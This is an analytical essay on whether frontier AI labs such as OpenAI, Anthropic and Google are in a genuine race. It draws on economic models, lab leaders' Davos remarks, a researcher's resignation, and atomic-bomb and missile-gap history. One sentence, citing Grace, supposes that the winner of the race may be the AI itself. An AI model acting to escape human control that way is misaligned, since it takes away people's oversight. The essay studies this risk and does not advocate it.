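# Are frontier AI labs in a genuine race, and does one lab's better model speed up its rivals?

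## What counts as a race between AI labs

Frontier AI labs are companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. In late 2026, the leading labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The leaders are close together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The blogger Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many benchmark tests, at its most expensive setting, but that the top models tied at 62 at a more ordinary setting.

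People inside and outside frontier AI labs say the labs are in a race, and many add that every new model makes the other labs go faster. Either claim could be true without the other. The first means that getting somewhere first is worth a good deal and that each lab sets its pace by the others. The second means that one lab's release makes its rivals develop faster than they otherwise would have. A lab that worries about the dangers of its own technology needs to know whether each claim is true. It gives up little by slowing down if being first is worth little, and it doesn't have to hold back a model for fear of speeding up its rivals if its releases don't have that effect.

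### Four situations that share a name

People use the word "race" loosely. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), a race to recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems), and races for talent, for the best models and for the top test scores. Such lists cover at least four different situations, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

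The mildest kind of race is ordinary competition for customers. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 8 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 40 dollars per million of output, down from 10 and 50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Phone makers compete in much the same way, and a company doesn't have to be first, because customers can switch to a newer product if they prefer it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors who argue against the idea of a US-China AI race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that users also care about cost, response time, style and reliability, and that the labs' leaderboard rankings change from month to month.

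In a more serious sense, a race is a contest in which the order of arrival decides who wins a prize. In the economic theory of patent races, the first inventor takes the patent and the others get nothing. Most real markets are less extreme, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much being first matters. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, against any one rival, by $e^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is zero, the prize is a lottery and a head start doesn't help. If $\kappa$ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075 per month, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan chose this value so that the labs in the model would put half their computing power into research, and did not measure it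 from the AI market. The true value is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that it is low in most fields because whoever comes second can usually steal the technology and catch up.

Mutual response is a separate matter, and means that each lab's speed depends on the speed of the others, whatever the reason. It doesn't require a prize. Two joggers on the same path may each speed up when they hear the other's footsteps, even if neither has anything to win.

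The last situation is an arms race driven by fear. Each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and each then takes the other's extra effort as evidence that it was right. Arbel and Tokson describe this loop between states, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, and suggest that talk of a race can create one. The loop needs only two parties that watch each other, so people apply the same reasoning to companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes, and then rejects, the usual version for "both the US and China (or both Anthropic and OpenAI)", in which both would rather that neither built the technology, but each would rather build it whatever the other does. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that the only race to AGI that exists in practice is the one between companies, most of them based in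 the United States.

In a genuine race, a lab gains something real by arriving before its rivals, and each lab's speed depends on the others' progress. A perceived race requires only that labs hurry because they believe they are in one, whether or not arriving first would gain them much.

Writers on AI safety often include reduced caution in what they mean by a race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "race dynamics" for the pressure to put speed of development ahead of careful testing, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics partly by the greater risk that developers release unsafe systems. The worry is reasonable, but faster development and less testing are separate effects, and a lab can do either without the other.

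### Behaviour, belief and interest

Racing, pausing and pacing describe how fast a lab goes, without explaining why it chose that speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, where one is racing and zero is pausing. Pacing, as lab leaders now use the word, lies in between. A lab that paces deliberately improves its models more slowly than it could, so that safety work can keep up.

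What a lab's leaders believe is a second question, and what would serve the lab is a third. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates the difference with a room of chess champions who play chess as hard as they can when all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and if they want to win a prize they have picked the wrong game. Grace also describes cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get its horse in before its enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

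Grace insists on the distinction because people use the importance of winning to justify moving fast even when it greatly harms others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, since they assume their rivals are committed to the race. Both justifications depend on the actual incentives, not on whether everyone is running. In TIME, Grace adds that the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be against even a selfish player's interests. Whether it is depends on how much danger the labs share and how much each can reduce that danger by slowing down.

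The three matters also call for different evidence. A chief executive's memo urging staff to beat a competitor is good evidence of what the executive believes but weak evidence that arriving first would bring an advantage, and it doesn't show whether the staff then worked any faster.

### A rival's response, in numbers

A response to a rival is the change in one lab's speed that a change in another lab's progress causes. For two labs, A and B, the simplest way to write it is

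speed of B = a constant + $b$ × speed of A.

The constant stands for everything that would move lab B regardless of what lab A does, including B's chips, staff, money and ambitions. The number $b$ is how strongly B responds to A. Suppose A follows the same kind of equation, with the same $b$.

Suppose A adds 10 units of effort for reasons unrelated to B, and $b$ is 0.4. B responds by adding 4 units, A then adds another 1.6, B adds 0.64, and the responses keep shrinking. In total, A adds $10/(1-b^2)$, or 11.9 units, and B adds $10b/(1-b^2)$, or 4.8. If $b$ is zero, A adds only the original 10 and B does not change. If $b$ is −0.4, B cuts its effort by 4, A responds by adding 1.6, B cuts a little more, and B's effort ends up 4.8 units lower.

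| Response $b$ | Change in A's speed | Change in B's speed | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +11.9 | +4.8 | +16.7 |
| 0 | +10.0 | 0 | +10.0 |
| −0.4 | +11.9 | −4.8 | +7.1 |

A gains as much speed when B chases it as when B gives up, so an observer can't tell from the leader's acceleration whether its rivals feel pushed. The same calculation applies in reverse when a lab holds back. If A drops 10 units, B slows by 4.8 when $b$ is 0.4 and speeds up by 4.8 when $b$ is −0.4.

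$b$ could be positive because B may fear losing customers or may learn something from A's model. Economists have long had reasons to expect a negative $b$ in some markets, since a firm that has fallen too far behind may decide that catching up is not worth the money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites work by Aghion and colleagues in which innovation follows an upside-down U, rising with competition up to a point and then falling.

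In Gan's model, the response can have either sign, depending on how large the prize is compared with the value a lab keeps whether it wins or not. When one of several evenly matched labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is large enough, and speed up if it is smaller. For the others to slow, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a lab keeps anyway if there are three labs, and more than eight times if there are four. Gan's main case has three labs and is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small change by one lab. But when one lab cuts research from 50 percent of its computing power to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35. A single fixed $b$ is therefore a simplification, because the response can vary with the size of the change, and probably also with which lab is ahead.

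A change in the equation's constant can also look like a race. Suppose cheaper chips add 10 units to the constants of both labs while $b$ is zero. Both labs go 10 units faster, and on a chart they look as if they are chasing each other. Cheaper chips are a common cause here, something that speeds up all labs at once and so looks like mutual response. A research idea that everyone reads in the same month would have the same effect. To distinguish a common cause from mutual response, an observer needs an event that moved one lab without changing the others' circumstances.

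### What "speeding up" means

When people claim that a release sped up a rival, they may mean that the rival released its next model earlier. They may also mean that the rival reached some capability internally sooner, regardless of when it announced this, or that its rate of progress rose and stayed higher. These claims differ greatly in importance, and the evidence people cite usually concerns release dates.

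Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI, in TecAdmin's words, "answered with" GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a public release. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something very near it, before 9 November, so Anthropic's release may have changed when OpenAI released its model but can hardly have changed when OpenAI first had the capability. Similarly, a lab that releases a model a month early by cutting a month of testing does not gain the capability any sooner.

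Counting releases has the same weakness. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race has quickened", 2026) counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year so far. Many of them are small, cheap versions for everyday work, so the count measures how often the companies release products rather than how fast the frontier moves.

The gap between public and internal models may also be widening. Drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, the public record would show a slowdown while capability kept rising, and rivals would have less to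 respond to. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays before internal progress becomes visible make mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Reaching a capability level earlier is different from progressing at a faster rate. Suppose B learns a trick that saves it two months. It then reaches every later level two months sooner, but the saving doesn't grow. If B instead works 10 percent faster, the saving keeps growing, from about one month over what would have been a year of progress to just over two months over what would have been two years. Changes in research effort also don't change dates proportionally. In Gan's model, when a lab halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50 to 25 percent, the time it needs to reach AI that surpasses human scientists rises only from 18 to 22.1 months, because its stock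 of chips keeps growing.

The argument about releases depends most on the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a rival reaches a given capability than it would have if the other lab had not released its model. Nobody can observe when the rival would have reached that capability without the release, so any figure for the speed-up relies on an estimate of that date.

### Either one without the other

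Labs can be in a race even if no lab's release speeds up the others. When Gan models four or five labs, each devotes 95 percent of its computing power to research, the most the model allows, so a rival's release cannot make any of them go faster. They are still racing, because competition drives their research share up from the 11 percent that each would devote if there were only two labs. Even without a maximum, a release would have little effect on a lab that expected it, because that lab would already have adjusted its pace.

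The reverse case needs only spillover, which is knowledge that passes from one lab to another without payment. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. According to Arbel and Tokson, competitors then turned their efforts to a goal they now knew was reachable. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in the same way. Arbel and Tokson deny that AI has a finish line or any lasting prize for reaching a capability first. If they are right, o1 sped up a rival without a genuine race. But the four-month gap does not prove that o1 sped up DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson themselves say researchers had suspected for years that giving a model more computing time to answer would unlock new abilities, and DeepSeek may already have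 been far along with its own reasoning model before September.

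## The case that the labs are in a genuine race

People who think the labs are in a genuine race seldom lay out the whole argument, but most versions have five steps:

1. The first lab to build sufficiently advanced AI wins a very large prize.
2. The prize may last, because AI that can do AI research would let the leader improve faster than everyone behind it.
3. Rivals are close enough to get there first if the leader eases off.
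4. No lab can bind the others to slow down.
5. So each lab goes faster than it would if it were alone.

Much of the support for these steps comes from people who work at the labs or used to. They know things outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to slant what they say, so their testimony deserves more weight when it goes against their interests. A chief executive who claims that rivals leave him no choice is excusing his own company's speed, and talk of an enormous prize helps attract investors. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complains that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

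### A prize that might last

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025, and that a model's revenue rises steeply with its ability. If so, a better model is worth a great deal. But he also said that 2025 had been a good year for both Google and Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one lab can win. His figures support the view that being near the front brings a large reward, but they don't show how much of that reward depends on being first. That question concerns each lab's real interests, and answering it requires better evidence than a chief executive's account of his own company's sales.

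The second step depends on recursive self-improvement, which lab leaders call closing the loop. At Davos, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked whether this would happen or whether AI would be a more normal technology in which followers can catch up. Hassabis replied that AI would definitely not be a normal technology, but that nobody yet knew whether the loop could close completely. He expected it to work in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its answers quickly. Natural science is slower because someone may have to run an experiment, and robotics needs physical hardware. Amodei was more confident that AI would speed up its own development, but he too listed steps it can't easily speed up, such as making chips and training the next model.

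Neither man's answer covered whether the first lab to close the loop would stay ahead. That would require the leader's research to speed up by more than its rivals can make up through copying, hiring or finding the same methods themselves. If the leader is three months ahead and each lab's research becomes five times faster when it reaches a certain level, the follower gets the same boost three months after the leader. The follower is still three months behind, but those three months now contain fifteen months' worth of research at the old pace. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do before the follower reaches the same point.

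There are signs that such a feedback loop has begun. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a mid-year essay, points out that Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, then the company's best model, while almost everyone outside the company could not. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a "strong expectation" from internal results that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to Business Standard. Pachocki has better information on this than almost anyone, but he is also a senior officer of a company that was preparing to sell shares. However, he also called for slowing down if safety work fell behind, which he would be less likely to do if he were trying to excite investors.

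### How close the rivals are

The third step has the firmest support, because outsiders can check it against released models. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting too little for their money. The essay described the contest between the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, as too close to call. Most insiders thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2025 and early 2026. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely considered as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and by November the top models were tied on at least one composite index.

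Google's position changed just as quickly. At Davos, Hassabis said that Gemini 3 had helped bring Google back to the top of the rankings, and four or five months later the essay described Google as failing to keep pace. A lab that eased off for half a year could reasonably expect to lose its place.

However, the same record counts against the second step. A lab whose lead disappears within months gained little lasting advantage from being first. Defenders of the argument can answer that these leads came before AI did much of the research, and Second Thoughts agrees that AI tools weren't good enough to make a dramatic difference to research until recently. That is fair, but the case for a lasting prize then depends on the future being unlike the past. So far, the closeness of the labs is better evidence of hard competition than of a contest that one lab can win for good.

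### Whether the labs could agree to slow down

The lab leaders' remarks at Davos came from two separate conversations. They were more complicated than the common claim that they prove the leaders want to stop and can't.

In the first, an interview with Hassabis alone, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him to imagine that the other big AI companies were willing to pause, as Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* recounts. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so."

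The second was the joint session with Amodei. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could prepare, but that it would require coordination. Amodei said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected before AGI, instead of the one or two he expected himself. When Minton Beddoes told him that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" that would slow both sides. His remedy was to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the remaining competition would then be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out."

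So when Amodei called an agreement very hard, he was talking about foreign adversaries, and he said nearly the reverse about a rival lab. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), instead presents the remark as an explanation of why firms can't coordinate. It also quotes Amodei as agreeing to Hassabis's pause with the words "I would prefer that." In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says those words, in reply to the suggestion that everyone should hope AGI takes a little longer. The Forum made the transcript with speech recognition and warns that it may contain errors, so the speaker could have been Amodei. Either way, the reply was about wanting more time, and nobody had just proposed a pause.

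Amodei also expressed confidence only in Hassabis, and an agreement between Anthropic and Google would do little if OpenAI carried on. Relations with OpenAI were worse. Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* describes the leaders of the three labs criticizing one another that week. Amodei's claim that China was moving at a similar pace is also open to question. Second Thoughts puts Chinese developers roughly eight months behind and suggests that they partly follow the American leaders, so their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

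Commentators, including Transformer and Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, usually describe the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab would rather keep going even if it knew that every other lab had stopped. Hassabis said he would favour pausing in that case. If he meant it, the labs instead have a problem of trust, which is easier to solve because each would stick to a pause as long as it believed the others were doing the same.

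Fudenberg and Koh show when each description fits. In their model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profit, $\pi$, rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, $\lambda$, is the probability per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and it depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got. When both firms are at the same level $t$, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does if

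$$\left.\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_i,t_j)}{\partial t_i}\right|_{t_i=t_j=t} > \lambda(t).$$

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a little more technology when the rival's technology stays the same. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent. If the month carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 5 percent, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops as well. A firm that stops alone falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates.

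In the dangerous case, the firms can stop without a contract if each sees immediately when the other stops. Neither goes past the point where the two sides of the inequality are equal, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, it can be rational for both firms to continue forever, which makes disaster certain. Low trust has the same effect when monitoring is imperfect, since a firm won't stop if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never does.

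This weakens the fourth step as people usually state it. Labs that can't bind one another may still stop together if they can watch one another and believe what they see. But stopping is permanent in the model, while a real lab that pauses can start again the following week, so its rivals learn much less from seeing it pause.

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It was concerned about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI wrote this more than four years before ChatGPT made AI a large business, so the fear of a race isn't just an excuse that the labs invented once they had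 customers to compete for. But the Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and was close enough, and in November 2026 OpenAI was still responding to Anthropic's new models with its own.

By September 2026, several insiders thought agreement between American labs had become more likely. Amodei published a call for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within days. This gives no lab power over another, but it suggests that the obstacle to agreement is mistrust, which labs can reduce, rather than a fixed determination to beat the others whatever the consequences.

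### Investors, chips and researchers

Some of the pressure to hurry comes from investors and has little to do with who reaches AGI first. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion at a later date. A company about to go public has good reason not to fall behind in the months before investors set its price. Martin notes that AI stocks fell the week the lab leaders called for a slowdown, and sees that reaction as a strong incentive not to act on such calls.

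Labs can resist the incentive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that same weekend that safety concerns would delay his company's offering. His statement is stronger evidence than a general wish to slow down because delay puts a company at a disadvantage, though OpenAI's timetable had already slipped before he made it.

Computing costs add to the pressure. Labs need enormous numbers of chips to train models and serve customers, and in mid-2026 demand was growing faster than supply. Second Thoughts reports that the rental price of the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip, had begun to rise sharply after years of decline, and that Anthropic was suffering frequent outages. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) links OpenAI's decision to test ads in ChatGPT to the rising cost of developing and running models. Google can pay for chips with money from its other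 businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors and on sales of their models. When Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether an independent lab could last until it earned enough, he said things would go well if Anthropic could produce the best models in the areas it focused on, and a lab with that plan can't comfortably let a rival's model stay better for long.

The labs also compete for researchers, who are drawn to labs with successful models. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's coding tools to Google's own, and Second Thoughts repeats a report that several threatened to leave if Google made them switch. A lab whose models fall behind may therefore lose the researchers it needs to catch up. But researchers also care about caution. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made worldwide news in September, had moved there from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's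 reputation for taking safety seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A lab that looks reckless could also lose staff, so competition for researchers encourages labs to build good models but not always to build them quickly.

These pressures make it likely that a lab responds to its rivals' progress, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would gain anything lasting from being first.

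### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

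Coxon gave up promised shares in Anthropic to say this. Staff must stay for six months before they own any, and he left after four, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as sharply, so he had no obvious financial motive. Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), confirmed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reports.

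Coxon also said that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If he is right, talk of danger is not mainly a sales pitch. He was not exposing a secret, which he acknowledged, according to Gizmodo. His resignation and the statements from Hubinger and Marks are strong evidence of what people at Anthropic believe and why they keep going, but a researcher there is much less well placed to know how long a lead would last or how quickly a rival is progressing out of public view.

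Even Coxon, the best-known witness for the race, told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" among his colleagues about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. This suggests that labs may be responding to rivals who are less threatening than they imagine. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a lab under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

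The motive Coxon attributes to Anthropic also changes the first step of the argument. The prize becomes the chance for a careful lab to build the most dangerous systems before a careless one does, rather than profit. That could justify hurrying even if the money went to whichever company had the best product each month, but it also makes a lasting lead more necessary. If a careless lab builds the same system six months later, the careful lab has only delayed the danger, unless it can use those months to find safety methods that the other lab will adopt or to persuade governments to step in. Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies show that people at Anthropic find this reasoning persuasive, but not that the lead would be long enough.

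The remaining claim is that each lab goes faster than it would alone. Hassabis called the industry "ferociously competitive" in his Bloomberg interview and described 100-hour weeks, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Nobody at Google has seen what Google would do without OpenAI and Anthropic, though some of those hours are plausibly due to them. A lab with no rivals would still have reasons to hurry if its revenue grew tenfold every time its models improved. *Racing to Ruin* gives some support to the idea that competition pushes labs, because in its model two competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a firm whose rival never got started. That result depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from advancing one's own technology. Both firms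 in the model also move at a fixed speed, so the result concerns how far they go before stopping and can't show that either goes faster.

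## The case that the race is mostly a belief

Someone could accept nearly everything that lab insiders report and still doubt that the labs are in a genuine race. Coxon and his former colleagues may be right about what people at Anthropic believe, but those people may be wrong about what they would gain by getting there first. Sceptics give three main reasons for doubt. AI development may have no end point that gives the first lab to reach it a lasting advantage. Capable people have wrongly believed they were in a race before. And even if every rival is racing, it may be a mistake to join them.

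### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that there is nothing to win in the AI race. The race to the Moon ended when one country got there first, but AI keeps improving, so whoever leads this year has to lead again next year. A state could win only by using a temporary lead to cripple the other side permanently, through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson suspect that politicians who talk about winning haven't considered what it would take.

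This argument is about the United States and China, and it is much weaker for companies. A state can't remove a rival without something close to war, but a company can buy its rival or drive it out of business. A lab can also lose permanently even if no one else wins anything lasting. If a lab depends on investors and they lose patience while its models are behind, it may not survive to catch up the following year.

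The argument that knowledge leaks carries over much better. Researchers move between American labs, as Coxon did, and anyone can pay to use a competitor's released model. One of Arbel and Tokson's examples involves two American companies. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and published it in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google. The example shows how quickly a lead can disappear once rivals know the method. It's weaker evidence of how soon rivals would learn a secret method, and leading labs now keep many of their methods secret.

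Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and know-how that is hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of rivals' staff. They are only partly right, because training a leading model also takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. A newcomer could hire someone who knows exactly how Claude works and still lack the chips to train a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have the chips, so the spread of knowledge is a good reason to doubt that one of them can keep a long lead over the other two, but a weaker reason to think that a newcomer could catch up with all three.

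The claim that AI products are interchangeable was about companies from the start. Arbel and Tokson cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks models are becoming a commodity, and a Google engineer's internal memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". They add that AI products show few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it and help explain why one social network can dominate for years. But they admit there are strong arguments on both sides, and that a lab might yet build a lasting advantage in cost, speed or ability.

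Arbel and Tokson concede that recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, because an AI system that could improve itself would compound its advantage quickly. But they doubt that the lead would last, because the growth would have to be exponential and most technologies bring diminishing returns. As evidence they cite scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. This relation is log-linear, so each equal step up in performance requires multiplying the resources again. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits. Unless self-improvement escapes these limits, they argue, competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves.

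How long a head start matters depends on how AI capability grows. Suppose one lab's AI starts improving itself three months before another's. If each lab's level rises with the square root of the months since it started, then after four months the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1. After a hundred months, they are at 10 and 9.85, so the gap has almost vanished. If the level doubles every three months instead, the leader stays at twice the follower's level for as long as the growth continues.

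Log-linear returns don't determine which of these would happen. If self-improving AI let a lab multiply its effective resources at a steady rate, its performance would also rise steadily, and the gap would neither close nor widen. So Arbel and Tokson's doubt rests mostly on the physical limits, which affect companies differently than countries. They note that China may be better placed than American labs to build power supply, but OpenAI has no such national advantage over Anthropic. If chips were the bottleneck, the lab with more of them could keep improving faster. Its lead might last, but because of its chips, whether or not it had reached self-improving AI first.

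The best reply to these arguments is that a lead may not need to last to matter. A January 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is sceptical of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to take control over everyone else. The author expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But the author makes an exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately. Even with the square-root growth above, the leader is twice as capable as the follower in the fourth month. Labs have done nothing permanent with leads of a few months so far, but none of those leads involved a system that could do most of the research itself.

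### Szilárd, Ellsberg and the missing rivals

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two groups of brilliant people who were wrongly convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy. It draws mainly on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and on *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, who was in the second group.

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd came to believe Hitler might get a bomb first. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP.

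Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a German bomb programme in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Citing the historian Adam Tooze, Belfield adds that materials and workers were scarce and the rest of the arms industry needed them. The project's chief scientist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire.

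The Americans carried on for three more years. In the autumn of 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its two bombs on Japan in August. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, but that is an untestable guess about what America would have spent in peacetime.

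The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, the Gaither Report, a US government study, warned of a "missile gap". By the following summer, the CIA and the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That could have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that studied nuclear strategy. He worked seventy-hour weeks and didn't join the pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

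In June 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. According to Belfield, the Soviets had decided in 1958 not to build a large force. Ellsberg realised that they had passed up their only chance to threaten a disarming first strike, so he had probably been wrong about their aims as well as their numbers. The US government classified the estimate above Top Secret, which helped the belief in a missile gap persist. That October, an American official revealed in a speech that the government knew there was no gap, and nine days later the Soviets tested the largest bomb in history. The United States didn't slow its missile programme.

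Belfield's evidence is stronger on what RAND's analysts believed than on why the Soviets built only four missiles. Ellsberg is an excellent witness to the analysts' beliefs, but he spent the rest of his career opposing nuclear weapons. The Soviets could have been showing restraint or waiting for a better missile, and neither his testimony nor the number of missiles can show for certain which it was.

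Belfield's own dates also complicate his lesson, because the Americans started before their rivals had decided not to race. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme eight months before Hitler turned one down, and the Gaither Report came out before the Soviets decided against a build-up. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar objection, that it suffers from hindsight bias. Given what Szilárd knew in 1939, a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was reason enough to act. Belfield agrees that both efforts were defensible at the start, but replies that better information would have been very valuable by 1942 or 1957. The clearer failure is that so little changed after the truth came out.

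Another reader complained that Belfield had picked cases that suited him, though the essay itself mentions errors in the other direction. The Americans expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets had one four years after the war. Belfield answered that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not a measure of how often people make such mistakes. So his cases show that clever, well-informed people can be badly wrong about a race, but not how likely AI labs are to be wrong now.

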